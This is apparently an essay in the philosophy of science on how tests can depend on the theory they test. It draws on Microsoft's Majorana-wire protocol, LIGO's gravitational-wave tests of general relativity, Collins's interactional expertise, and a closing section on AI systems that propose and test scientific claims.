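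A device passes if, for some group of settings, it has peaks at both ends of the wire and an open gap, and if the gap closes around the edge of that group. This is better than looking for peaks alone, because a defect at one end is much less likely to be mistaken for a change along the whole wire.

Measured currents are never exactly zero, so the physicists must decide how small a current counts as none. They used simulated wires as a surrogate signal to choose this and other thresholds, since they could calculate which settings of those wires were topological. In 2023 Microsoft reported that several real devices had passed. The team had found no false positives in its simulations and, from the number of cases tried, estimated the chance that a pass is wrong at less than 8 per cent. Microsoft Quantum's *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) repeats that this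 figure depends on simulated data and data from real devices following the same probability distribution.

That condition is demanding because the 8 per cent is a share of all passes, so it depends on how common topological settings are in the simulations and how often the protocol mistakes an ordinary setting for a topological one. If topological settings are rarer in real wires than in the simulations, a larger share of passes will be wrong, as in the Bayesian example with one true claim in a hundred.

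The protocol does fairly well on the first question of the working test, because real devices can fail it, and one device in the 2023 paper did. But its error rate comes from simulations built on the physicists' own theory of the wires, and they have no independent check on how well that rate carries over to real wires.

### Legg's objections and Microsoft's replies

Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, reanalysed the data and code that Microsoft had released. In *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025), he argues that the protocol's verdict can depend on how much data the physicists collect. Device B passed with magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla. It failed when Legg removed the data below 1.8 tesla, even though the data still included the supposedly topological region at about 2 tesla. This happened because the code ignores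 any current between the ends that is below 5 per cent of the largest value in the data set. Removing the largest value lowers this threshold, so a current that the code previously ignored can count as a sign that there is no gap.

Microsoft Quantum replied that such changes can alter the verdict on particular settings without making the protocol unreliable overall. When the team lowered the maximum field from 3 to 2.5 tesla in its simulations, more than 80 per cent of the passing regions survived. For the wire design it checked, the upper limit on false passes was 9 per cent. Both sides can be right, because a test may have a low average error rate and still give a fragile verdict on one device. But Microsoft's answer again relies on the simulations, whereas Legg's example came from a real wire.

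Legg also found that Microsoft had used one version of the code on the simulations and another on the experiments. The experimental version produced a false positive when applied to the simulations. Microsoft agreed that the versions differed, but counted only one false positive in about 700 regions and said that its limit of 8 per cent still held. On these figures the mistake matters little for the error rate, but the original result of no false positives was not a test of the procedure Microsoft applied to its devices.

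A third objection concerns what counts as a correct answer. Physicists can calculate the scattering invariant for each simulated setting, a number that is negative in the topological phase of a long wire. The 2021 protocol required a value below −0.9. In 2023 Microsoft accepted any negative value, at either end of the wire and for any one setting of the junctions connecting the wire to its contacts. A passing region needed only one such point to count as correct. Legg calculates that 37.7 per cent of the points in the second-stage simulations qualify under this rule, but only 0.9 per cent would if the value had to be negative at both ends for every junction setting.

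Microsoft answered that only about 10 per cent of all simulated settings are topological, and that the share is higher in the second stage because the first has already removed unpromising ones. This explains the gap between the two figures. Microsoft also argued that a correct pass is hard to achieve by accident, since the region must have stable peaks and an open gap as well. That is fair, but a looser definition makes the low number of false positives in the simulations less meaningful.

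The simulations may also leave something out. Legg and three colleagues had earlier described a wire without Majorana states in which the gap seems to close and reopen. Microsoft physicists said the wire failed their protocol, even with only one junction setting. Legg, Hess and colleagues obtained the data and reported in *Remarks on comment by Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum* (2023) that the wire passed in four regions. Microsoft usually measures several junction settings, which should make such mistakes less likely, but Legg notes that Microsoft had only one for Device D, which it counted as a pass.

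Microsoft used the protocol to choose where to operate new devices, and reported in 2025 that it could read whether the number of electrons in a wire was odd or even. In *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Legg writes that the conductance data from those operating points appear to show no gap. Coding errors had also hidden other regions that passed the protocol. Microsoft had not tried its readout in those regions, where it should also have worked if the company's interpretation was correct. This is a strong criticism, because a failed readout there would have counted against the theory.

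In a reply published alongside it, Microsoft corrected one of the coding errors and said that the region it had used still passed. It argued that the protocol was "solely" a tuning tool and played no part in interpreting the readout. The readout came from changes in the device's capacitance (its ability to store charge), which Microsoft said would have disappeared in a wire without a gap. The changes disappeared, as expected, when the team cut the loop in the circuit or injected stray particles.

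If Microsoft's analysis of the capacitance does not assume a gap, it is an independent check on the gap. It is weaker evidence of a topological phase, because Microsoft said in its 2025 response that explaining the signal required, at minimum, a suitable low-energy state connecting the two ends, and did not say that this had to be a Majorana state. Microsoft also called the capacitance and conductance measurements together "very strong evidence" of Majorana states. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the protocol was only a tuning tool. If the conductance measurements count as evidence, Legg's objections to them matter.

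*Reflection Zeros Set the Scattering Invariant of Finite Majorana Wires* (Krasnok, 2026), a theoretical paper from November, describes the existence of Majorana states in such devices as still debated. Microsoft used the sign of the scattering invariant to decide which of its simulated wires were topological. Krasnok calculates that in a wire of limited length, a negative invariant shows only that the two end states affect each other less than the contacts affect them. It does not prove that the wire is in a protected phase, and ordinary states can imitate it.

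## How did LIGO test general relativity with detectors that rely on it?

Until September 2015, gravitational-wave physicists had no known example of what they were looking for, just as Microsoft's physicists had none. That month LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, recorded the first signal that physicists generally accepted as a gravitational wave. They then used the signal to test general relativity, although they had relied on the theory to search for the signal and to work out what had produced it.

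### The 2015 detection

LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each works much like Michelson and Morley's apparatus, but with a laser beam and arms four kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the two halves of the beam combine. The change in length is about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/200 of the distance that heat moved the ends of Weber's bars.

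The first program to detect the signal used no waveforms calculated from general relativity. It was a burst search, which looks for brief surges of energy that appear in both detectors together. According to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a review of the field, it raised an alert within three minutes, and two similar programs confirmed the signal within hours. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) stresses that these searches required few assumptions about the shape of the wave.

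LIGO's physicists then ran a template search on the data from 12 September to 20 October. It has three steps:

1. Physicists use general relativity to calculate the waves that merging pairs of black holes or other dense objects would produce, for a wide range of masses and spins. Each calculated wave is a template.
2. A computer slides each template along the data, multiplies the two together at every instant and adds up the results. If the template matches a real wave, the contributions pile up, while those from noise largely cancel. When signal and noise are equally strong, 100 readings might give a total of 100 from the signal and only about 10 from the noise.
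3. If the same template gives a high total in both detectors at almost the same moment, the computer records a candidate.

Two separate programs matched the same template to the September signal, which physicists named GW150914 after its date. The signal-to-noise ratio was 24.

The physicists used Weber's method of shifting one detector's record in time against the other's to estimate how often noise alone could imitate such a signal. For the burst search, they used more than a million different shifts to turn about 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years of chance coincidences. No chance coincidence of the same class was as strong as GW150914. Because the search sorts events into three classes, the physicists divided the 67,400 years by three and concluded that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in 22,500 years.

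The template search gave a stronger result, with a false alarm rate of less than once in 203,000 years, according to *GW150914* (2016). LIGO's announcement, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016), gives the two results as 4.6 standard deviations for the burst search and more than 5.1 for the template search. With three times as much data, the physicists lowered the limit on the template search's false alarm rate to once in 1.6 million years, as they report in *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016).

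### What the two searches show together

Doboszewski and Elder argue that each search makes up for a weakness in the other. The template search might find only signals that general relativity predicts, but the burst search found the same signal without those templates, so the detection did not depend on them. The burst search accepts waves of almost any shape, so noise can more easily pass as a signal. LIGO's physicists use such searches to find loud noise and throw out poor data. A surge that also matches the calculated signal from a merger is much less likely to be noise.

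Signals sometimes stand further above the noise in the burst search than in the template search, as did two later events that Doboszewski and Elder mention, GW191230 and GW200225.

However, both searches used the same data from the same detectors. Their agreement is good evidence that the templates did not create the signal, but it cannot reveal a fault that produced a false wave in the data. To find such a fault, physicists depend on two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart and on checks of the instruments.

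Even with the burst search, the tests could miss a faint wave that differs greatly from what general relativity predicts. Such a wave might match no template and be too weak for the burst search to detect. The latest tests include only events that appeared in at least two detectors and have a false-alarm rate of no more than once in 1,000 years. Five events from 2023 qualified only after physicists reran two template searches with updated settings.

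### From the wave to the black holes

Detecting a gravitational wave is less circular than working out what made it. To estimate the masses and spins of two black holes, physicists use a model that calculates the wave any given pair would produce, then use Bayesian inference to find which pairs best explain the data. The most accurate models come from computer simulations of Einstein's equations, because nobody has an exact solution for two merging black holes.

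The results can be very precise. GW250114, recorded in January 2025, had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 80, higher than any earlier signal. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, estimate that the two black holes had 33.6 and 32.2 times the mass of the sun, and that the one they formed had 62.7. Each figure has an uncertainty of only about one solar mass, but calculating that uncertainty assumes that general relativity is correct.

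If general relativity were slightly wrong, the analysis would still return a pair of black holes that obey it, because it looks only for the pair whose predicted wave best fits the data. For example, gravitational waves might fade slightly faster on their way to Earth than the theory predicts. Physicists judge distance partly by the wave's strength, so they would overestimate the distance to the black holes and might not notice the error. Telescopes can't check the masses either, because the black holes give off no light. Doboszewski and Elder therefore consider this the most serious case of theory-ladenness they examine. It threatens to become inferential circularity when physicists use the estimates to confirm general relativity.

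### Looking for leftovers

In the residuals test, physicists subtract the best-fitting wave calculated from general relativity from the data and check whether anything but noise remains. If general relativity describes the wave correctly, the remaining data should contain no pattern shared by the detectors. A program that does not use relativistic templates searches for such a pattern. The physicists then run the same program on 200 nearby stretches of data without a known signal to see how often noise alone produces one as strong.

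LIGO runs this test with its partners, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) tested general relativity with 91 events, and *GWTC-5.0* (2026) raised the total to 168 in July. The collaborations found only noise in the residuals. For the two of the 72 new events whose residuals looked least like noise, noise alone would leave a residual at least as large about 3 per cent of the time. About two such results would be expected by chance among 72 events.

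The result could have contradicted general relativity, so the test passes the first part of the working test. But it is not very sensitive. For two faint events, the upper limit on the leftover was larger than the signal itself. *GWTC-5.0* notes that more specific tests are better at detecting departures from the theory, especially those spread over a long signal.

*A Catalog-Wide Study of Gravitational-Wave Residuals in GWTC-4 and GWTC-5* (Qin, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic limit, which a critic of the circularity would fear: a wrong description of the black holes can still fit the data well enough that only apparent noise remains. The study took 38 of the clearer events and subtracted from the data the waves predicted by each of two models, both based on general relativity. For some events, the models give noticeably different estimates of the black holes' properties, so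 at least one estimate must be wrong. Yet the residuals looked like noise with either model.

### Before and after the collision

Physicists can also split the signal and check whether its early and late parts give consistent estimates of the final black hole's mass and spin. The early part comes from two black holes circling each other, and the late part from the merged black hole settling down. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) reports that the two mass estimates for that signal differed by 2 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 7 per cent, and the two spin estimates by 1 per cent, with an uncertainty of 11 per cent. This one signal constrained the theory about as tightly as 30 earlier ones combined.

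Both estimates assume general relativity, but they can still disagree, much as Regnault's mercury thermometers did. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an error that affected both parts in the same way would not show up. Narayan and colleagues showed that the test can also produce false disagreements, even for ordinary mergers, so the collaborations left it out of *GWTC-5.0*.

Abac and colleagues designed a more careful version to test a theorem of Stephen Hawking's. It states that the total area of black holes' horizons, the surfaces from which nothing can escape, never decreases. For a black hole of mass *m* and spin *χ* (from 0 for no spin to 1 for the maximum), general relativity gives the area as

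*A* = 8π(*Gm*/*c*²)²(1 + √(1 − *χ*²))

The area grows by about 57 per cent, given the masses above, a final spin of 0.68 and almost no spin beforehand. This calculation doesn't test Hawking's theorem, because the masses come from a model of the whole signal in which the theorem already holds.

The physicists therefore excluded the middle of the signal. They estimated the first two areas from data ending about 14 milliseconds before the peak, and the final area from data starting about 3.5 milliseconds after it. The final area could now have come out smaller, but it came out larger by 4.4 standard deviations, compared with about 2 in similar analyses of GW150914.

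This is a good example of making a circular test less circular. Abac and colleagues say they still assumed that the black holes followed a nearly circular orbit, that general relativity is accurate away from the collision, and that it correctly describes an undisturbed black hole. If any of these assumptions is wrong, their estimates of the areas may be wrong.

### Five strategies against circularity

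Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies that scientists use when their methods depend heavily on theory. Some of their examples come from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes whose image of the region around the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 was published in 2019.

| Strategy | What scientists do | Example | Possible for a single black-hole merger? |
|---|---|---|---|
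| Independent evidence | Reach the same result by another route | Estimating the mass of M87's black hole from the motion of stars and gas | No |
| Weakening | Vary an assumption and state a less precise result | Blurring the image of M87's black hole | No |
| Explicit alternatives | Compare the data with the predictions of a particular rival | Checking the image against wormholes and other exotic objects | Yes |
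| Generic effects | Look for something that many rivals predict | Searching for echoes after a merger | Yes |
| Parameterization | Add adjustable numbers to the theory and see whether the data favour a change | Altering the formula for how two black holes spiral together | Yes |

Physicists have no independent evidence about a pair of merging black holes, because the gravitational wave is all they will ever receive from the pair. Merging neutron stars can also give off light, which physicists can use as independent evidence.

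The blurred image is an example of weakening. In *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder explain that the telescope's team used several imaging methods, some of which gave sharper pictures than others. The team blurred the sharper pictures to match the least sharp, so that it would not claim detail that depended on the choice of method. Doboszewski and Elder think the same approach would remove too much for a merger, because an estimate that fitted every plausible theory of gravity would give little information about the black holes. Physicists can also compare different waveform models, as Qin and colleagues did, but if all the models come from general relativity, they can find mistakes in how the theory was applied but not a mistake in the theory itself.

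Physicists have started to use specific rival theories in these tests. In one, dynamical Chern–Simons gravity, a merged black hole would ring at slightly different frequencies than general relativity predicts. A length sets the strength of this effect, and the collaborations calculated from GW250114 that it must be less than about 32 or 40 kilometres, depending on how the black hole vibrates. They call the limit approximate because they did not compare the data with full waveforms from the rival theory. This approach also works only for rival theories that someone has already developed.

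Physicists do not need a complete rival to general relativity to search for generic effects. If the merged object had a surface instead of a horizon, some of the wave might bounce off it and arrive later as an echo. A companion paper, also called *GWTC-4.0* (2026), reports four searches for echoes. Two used templates for particular kinds of echo, and two looked for any extra energy after the merger. The results were consistent with general relativity, and the collaborations dropped these searches from *GWTC-5.0* because they did not expect much stronger limits. They still look for another generic effect, vibrations in directions that general relativity does not allow, and have found no strong evidence of it.

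### Adding adjustable numbers

Parameterization is the strategy that LIGO's physicists have used most extensively. As two black holes spiral together, general relativity gives the timing of the wave as a sum of terms. In simplified form, physicists replace the coefficient *φ* of one term with

(1 + *δ*)*φ*

and let the data determine *δ*. General relativity predicts that *δ* is zero. (Where the theory gives a coefficient of zero, they look for any nonzero value instead.) For GW250114, they found *δ* = 0.00 ± 0.03 for the leading term. Combining suitable events from the previous catalogue had given an uncertainty of 0.09. In *GWTC-5.0*, the limits on the various terms were between 1.2 and 2.6 times tighter than in *GWTC-4.0*.

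This test starts from general relativity but doesn't guarantee a result that agrees with it, since the data can yield a nonzero *δ*. The physicists also don't need to know which rival theory might explain a nonzero value. But they usually change one term at a time and keep the rest of general relativity, so they could miss a rival that looked completely different.

Researchers use the same method for the ringing of the merged black hole. In GW250114, the frequency of the main tone was within a few per cent of general relativity's prediction. Results that combine several events have agreed less well with the theory. In *GWTC-4.0*, the prediction lay at the edge of the region containing 98.6 per cent of the probability when events were combined one way, and 99.3 per cent when they were combined another way, though both figures were quite uncertain. In *GWTC-5.0*, the prediction was still in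 the tails of the combined result, but the agreement had improved because of GW250114.

The physicists have suggested several explanations, including irregular noise, unrealistic starting assumptions about the black holes, the small number of events and bias in which signals enter the sample. Each explanation attributes the discrepancy to an auxiliary assumption rather than to general relativity, which Duhem said a physicist can always do. That seems reasonable for now, because a few results this far out are not surprising among so many tests, and the clearest signal agrees well with the theory. The physicists also published the awkward figure, so others can check it against later events.

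Doboszewski and Elder conclude that even the estimates of mass and spin, their hardest case, justify some optimism. I would give the most weight to the tests that could easily have failed, such as those of Hawking's theorem and the adjustable numbers.

### The secret false signals

Before 2015, LIGO's leaders also tested their searches by having a few people put false signals into the detectors. Nobody else knew the signals were false until the end, so the scientists who analysed the data could practise on something that might be real. Two of these blind injections became known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog.

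A blind injection is a surrogate signal that tests people as well as machines. It resembles Chadwick's trick on Pettersson's assistants, except that LIGO secretly added a cause instead of removing one. It can show that the scientists would recognise the kind of wave it imitates, but not that nature produces such waves or that they affect a detector exactly as the injection does.

Collins watched the scientists analyse both events. He found that the data alone did not settle what an injected signal meant, although he had expected such a signal to be decisive because it was artificial. The analysis relied on assumptions and habits that nobody could justify by calculation or logic, and the scientists had to agree among themselves on how to proceed.

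The 2015 detection involved a choice of this sort. When the physicists shifted the two detectors' records in time to count chance coincidences, GW150914 in one record sometimes lined up with noise in the other. They had to decide whether to count these pairs as chance coincidences or exclude them because they contained a real signal. They kept the pairs when judging GW150914, which made the detection look slightly less certain, and removed them when judging the next strongest event. Both decisions were sensible, and the first was cautious, but neither followed from the data alone. Collins is right that such choices require agreement, but that doesn't mean any choice would have been as good. In this case, the physicists announced a detection even after making the choice that weakened their evidence for it.

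### Judging detectors by their outcomes

Collins counts about half a dozen other claims to have detected gravitational waves between Weber's work and 2015, all of which physicists rejected after fierce arguments. He asks why almost nobody doubted the 2015 detection. As a methodological relativist, he does not let himself answer that it was real, so he points to a change in what physicists take for granted. He says they can now judge the competence of gravitational-wave experiments "by reference to their outcomes".

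If he is right, gravitational-wave detectors have become more like the TEA laser. Physicists know roughly what a working detector should record, so a detector that missed a strong wave recorded by others would probably be faulty.

LIGO's physicists normally calibrate the detectors by using lasers to push the mirrors by known amounts. In September 2024, a mismatch between two settings at Hanford distorted its measurements of the strength of gravitational waves by up to about 20 per cent. *GW240925 and GW250207* (2026) describes how LIGO and its partners measured this error from a gravitational wave by assuming that the wave had the form general relativity predicts. The result agreed with the ordinary calibration but was less precise. Comparing the two methods also exposed a long-standing inconsistency in how the physicists had handled calibration errors in their analysis.

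The second signal arrived in February 2025, when the Hanford detector had not yet stabilized and had no reliable calibration. This time the physicists needed the wave to correct the detector. They were using waves to find out how well a detector was working, which Weber's critics could not do in the 1970s because they had no known wave to test a bar with.

The first case supports the method, because the lasers provided an independent check. The second requires more care, because if physicists use general relativity to correct the Hanford data and then test the theory with the same data, they may remove the discrepancy they are looking for. Livingston and Virgo were working normally at the time, so a test could rely mainly on them. *GW240925 and GW250207* says that such signals could provide strict tests of general relativity if physicists properly allow for calibration errors.

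Doboszewski and Elder base confidence on checks that do not depend on physicists agreeing, such as the burst search, whereas Collins explains how physicists behave once they agree. I think Doboszewski and Elder's account better explains why the first detection deserved belief. In 2015 nobody could yet judge LIGO by whether it recorded the waves it should, but the physicists had already calibrated the mirrors, practised on fake signals and measured how often they could mistake noise for a signal.

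Yet these checks have not removed the need for trust. In the 1970s, several groups could each afford to build a bar detector, whereas LIGO and Virgo had cost about 1.1 billion dollars by 2015. Doboszewski and Elder point out that independent groups can rarely repeat experiments on this scale. Most of the checks therefore come from within the collaborations, whose members often share software. In 2025, members found an error in Bilby, a program they use for many of their estimates, that had made the results look slightly too precise. Running the same program on more events would not have revealed the error. They expected its effect to be small and corrected most of the affected results for GW250114.

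## Can someone without a theory's concepts judge its tests?

Most people who check LIGO's results work inside the collaborations and learned general relativity long before they saw the data. An outsider who has not learned a theory can still judge part of a test of it. How large a part depends on whether the outsider is choosing what to measure, reading the instrument, or interpreting what the reading shows about the claim.

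The three jobs are easy to tell apart in Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century experiment to measure how fast a signal travels along a nerve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ran a current into one end of a nerve fibre and attached the other end to a muscle, which contracted when the signal arrived. The times were too short to perceive, so he had the current deflect a needle and used the size of the deflection to calculate how long the current had flowed. He needed physiology to choose what to time. Interpreting the result required assuming that the deflection was proportional to the duration, but someone who had never heard of nerve signals could have read the needle.

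### Reading the instrument

Joseph Priestley's test of gases with nitric oxide, which he called "nitrous air", worked in much the same way. The experimenter only had to read the height of the water in a graduated tube. Antoine Lavoisier kept reporting the same heights as Priestley even after deciding that they measured oxygen and not phlogiston. The two men also gave similar figures for how long mice survived and candles burned in closed jars.

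Because Lavoisier changed his mind, this is better evidence than ordinary agreement between two observers. If his theory had determined what he read off the tube, his figures should have changed when his theory did.

The philosopher Robert Ackermann made the general point that an instrument "cannot change theories", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If an instrument reads 2 today, it will still read 2 in the same conditions after scientists adopt a new theory, though they may decide that the 2 means something else or no longer matters. Biologists kept trusting what they saw through microscopes after Ernst Abbe greatly changed the theory of how microscopes form an image. Measurements of the electron's magnetism likewise continued through classical physics, Niels Bohr's early quantum theory and the quantum mechanics that replaced it.

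Ackermann sets aside the skill needed to use an instrument properly, and skill was the weak point in Hans Pettersson's Vienna laboratory. When James Chadwick secretly blocked the particles, the assistants' counts of flashes hardly changed. Anyone who knew which counts were made with the particles blocked could have seen the problem, whatever they believed about atoms.

Chadwick's comparison discredited the counts but had no bearing on whether carbon releases hydrogen. Carbon could still break up even if the assistants reported flashes that were not there. Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch α-Partikeln*, explained why carbon was of special interest. Its atom weighs exactly three times as much as a helium atom, so if it released hydrogen, physicists would find it hard to maintain that nuclei are made as far as possible of helium nuclei.

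Chadwick could make the check only because he had access to the laboratory. In a 1969 interview, he recalled that his chief, Ernest Rutherford, thought scientists should settle disagreements in private, and gave the dispute with Vienna as an example (Weiner 1969, *Interview of James Chadwick*). Privacy may spare people embarrassment, but outsiders can compare two sets of counts only if somebody shows them both.

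Reading an instrument is simple only when its output contains little interpretation. Anyone can say which parts of a brain scan are red, but the colours depend on researchers' assumptions about blood and nerve cells. Similarly, physicists used templates from general relativity to calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of 24 for LIGO's first detection. Outsiders who treat such a figure as a plain reading have accepted part of the interpretation. Verbal reports can also include interpretation. A doctor may report that a feverish patient has red spots, symptoms of measles, or measles, but someone who has never heard of measles can confirm only the spots.

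### Choosing what to measure

Thomas Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching a stone swing on a string. Galileo thought of the stone as moving along part of a circle, so he would measure the length of the string, the angle of the swing and how long each swing took. The Aristotelian thought of it as a heavy body that the string was keeping from its natural fall, so he would weigh the stone, measure how high someone had lifted it, and time how long it took to come to rest.

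This is a thought experiment, since no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments survive. The Aristotelian could read every instrument correctly and still never collect the figures that Galileo's theory was about. He had no reason to time the swings, but he could have done so if Galileo had asked him to.

Particle physicists nearly made a more expensive mistake of this kind when they were looking for weak neutral currents, interactions in which a particle such as a neutrino strikes another without exchanging electric charge. The historian Peter Galison found that one group had originally given its detector a muon trigger, which would record an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The charged interactions the group had planned to study produce a high-energy muon, but neutral currents do not, so the detector would have missed them all. The group changed the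 trigger only after hearing how important neutral currents were to theory.

With the original trigger, a careful reader of the data could have reported for years that there was no sign of neutral currents. The report would have been accurate but worthless as evidence, because the design ruled out any other result. An outsider cannot discover this from the readings, and can ask whether the detector would have recorded the effect if it were real, but needs someone who knows the theory to answer.

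### Interpreting the result

Theory can also change which readings need explaining. Physicists studying cosmic rays found some particles that set off showers of other particles as they passed through matter, and some that went straight through. At first the showers seemed to need explaining. Then Robert Oppenheimer and Franklin Carlson calculated that electrons ought to produce showers. That left the penetrating particles, which turned out to be muons, as the ones without an explanation.

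Even people who share a theory may find different evidence convincing. In Gargamelle, another neutral-current experiment, several physicists gave particular weight to one photograph of a neutrino hitting an electron. Others found it decisive that the candidate events were spread through the detector differently from events caused by stray neutrons. An outsider would have to know how neutrons behave in such a detector to assess the second argument.

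Harry Collins thinks an outsider can learn enough to make such judgements without becoming a physicist. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) calls this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its members over a long period without doing their work. He argues that peer reviewers and managers of large projects depend on it because they often have to judge kinds of work they have never done.

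In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) base the idea on a difference between groups and individuals. A society whose members never sat down would not have our word "chair", but a person who is unable to sit can still learn what a chair is by growing up among people who sit.

Collins tested the idea on himself with an imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered separately. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. Collins regards the result as a sign of real understanding, though United Press International's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the panel.

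The test was easier to pass than it sounds. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules banned mathematical questions and that someone had to edit the answers to hide differences of style. The nine judges also saw only seven fixed answers from each person. The ban on mathematics is the most serious limitation for judging new theories, because a physicist often needs mathematics to find out what a theory predicts.

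Collins took a more elaborate test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. It had eight questions, and markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work also took the test. The table shows the average totals.

| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists | Collins |
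|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two physicists from unrelated fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |

The social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone's answers nearly the same score. The two physicists from unrelated fields were only a little better at marking, and one of them marked almost at random. The groups were tiny, but general scientific training seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the field when judging an explanation.

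Collins clearly distinguished the specialists from the others, but he made a mistake. On a question about why a future detector should go underground, he thought he was right and all the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier and that he had missed a later change in the field's understanding.

Critics doubt that conversation can teach as much as Collins claims. Selinger and Mix, in *On interactional expertise*, argue that he misunderstands the body's role in knowledge, and that he weakens the idea of interactional expertise by treating activists, journalists and administrators as equals in expertise. Ribeiro and Lima think that deep understanding always rests on practice. They add that an imitation game measures the judges' ability to draw out differences more than the pretender's knowledge. Replying in *A thousand words is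 worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that the judge affects the result, but point out that a pretender still has to give plausible answers.

Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, is closer to judging a test. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, so the real detectors' longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light into their arms. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling might add new noise, but he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

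Collins had found an auxiliary assumption that the prototype had not tested, even though he couldn't do the physics. But he was drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist. He also thought the decision should stay with Barish, who had to take responsibility for it.

### Predictions in a theory's own words

Few judges have ten years to learn to talk like a physicist. A quicker approach is to ask the theory's proponent for a predicted reading and check only that. But if Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend were right about language, this may fail for the predictions that matter most, because the old vocabulary may be unable to express what is new about the theory. Lavoisier could describe a gas as rich in oxygen, but Priestley did not believe oxygen existed. Two people can also both report a "temperature" but mean different things by it, if one thinks heat is a fluid and the other thinks it is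 the motion of particles.

The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept is only a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring something. If so, anyone could translate any prediction completely. But Priestley and Lavoisier carried out the same steps with the same kind of tube, so Bridgman's view would imply that they were using the same concept, even though they disagreed about what burning is.

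A translation therefore leaves out some of the theory, but it can still be good enough for a test. The proponent has to give instructions the judge can follow, using materials and equipment both can identify, and state the expected reading in advance, with a margin of error, on a scale both already use. Lavoisier could have told Priestley to add equal amounts of nitrous air to equal samples of ordinary air and the new gas, and predicted that the water would rise higher with the new gas. Priestley could have checked this without believing in oxygen.

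It would have been a poor test of oxygen, though, because Priestley could have expected the same water level by reasoning that the new gas contained less phlogiston. The predicted reading also has to differ from what the judge would expect if the theory were false.

Some claims can be only partly translated. Physicists can turn the claim that neutral currents exist into an instruction to record events without a muon and a prediction that there will be more of them than stray neutrons can produce. An outsider can count the events but has to rely on physicists for the number neutrons would produce, and Galison's account shows that the whole case depended on that number. Hawking's theorem about the area of black holes' horizons is even less translatable. An outsider can compare the wave LIGO recorded with a curve physicists have calculated, but no instrument displays a horizon's area, so physicists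 have to work it out from general relativity.

A judge who cannot get a translation could learn the language instead, as Collins did. But people who learn a field by talking with its members also learn whose work those members ignore. In 2015 a physics preprint server's automatic screening system still accepted Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts as normal, because only insiders knew that the field had stopped taking him seriously. That knowledge is useful, but a judge who has absorbed it is no longer a fully independent check on the field's opinion. And if a theory is so new that only its proponent understands it, there is no community to learn from.

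Even if the proponent provides a translation and the predicted reading appears, the judge still has to trust that the prediction follows from the theory, that the instruction creates the conditions the theory is about, and that nothing else would have given the same reading. The judge can directly confirm only that following the instruction produced the reading, which may be enough for someone who only wants to use the result.

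If the reading does not appear, the judge is in a weaker position, because the proponent can reply that the judge followed the instruction badly or that the translation was wrong, and the judge needs to know the theory to tell a good excuse from a bad one. After the failed replications, for example, Weber's side suggested that the waves lasted longer than his critics assumed. A judge who knew nothing about gravitational waves could not have said whether this was reasonable, but could have asked Weber beforehand which readings he would accept as a failure.

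## What changes when an AI system proposes the claim and helps to test it?

The groups that tried to repeat Weber's experiment had their own bars, electronics and programs, so a mistake in one laboratory usually did not affect the others. A single AI system can now propose a claim, choose an experiment to test it, control the equipment, analyse the data and grade the result. A mistaken assumption can then affect several of these steps, and their results may agree because they share the mistake.

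### From the hypothesis to the grade

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an early system that already did most of this, a robot called Adam that studied yeast genes. Adam stored biological knowledge and rival hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. A single false statement in Adam's stored knowledge could have ruled out the true hypothesis, made a useless experiment look informative, and distorted the interpretation of the result.

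An AI system learns about the physical world through instruments, databases and software, and errors can enter through any of them. This is so even if King is right that science suits AI partly because the physical world doesn't try to deceive anyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists mistakes that AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own, using tools) can make when they collect biological data, such as treating partial genomes as complete. Every later step would then use the incomplete genomes, and running the analysis again would reproduce the error.

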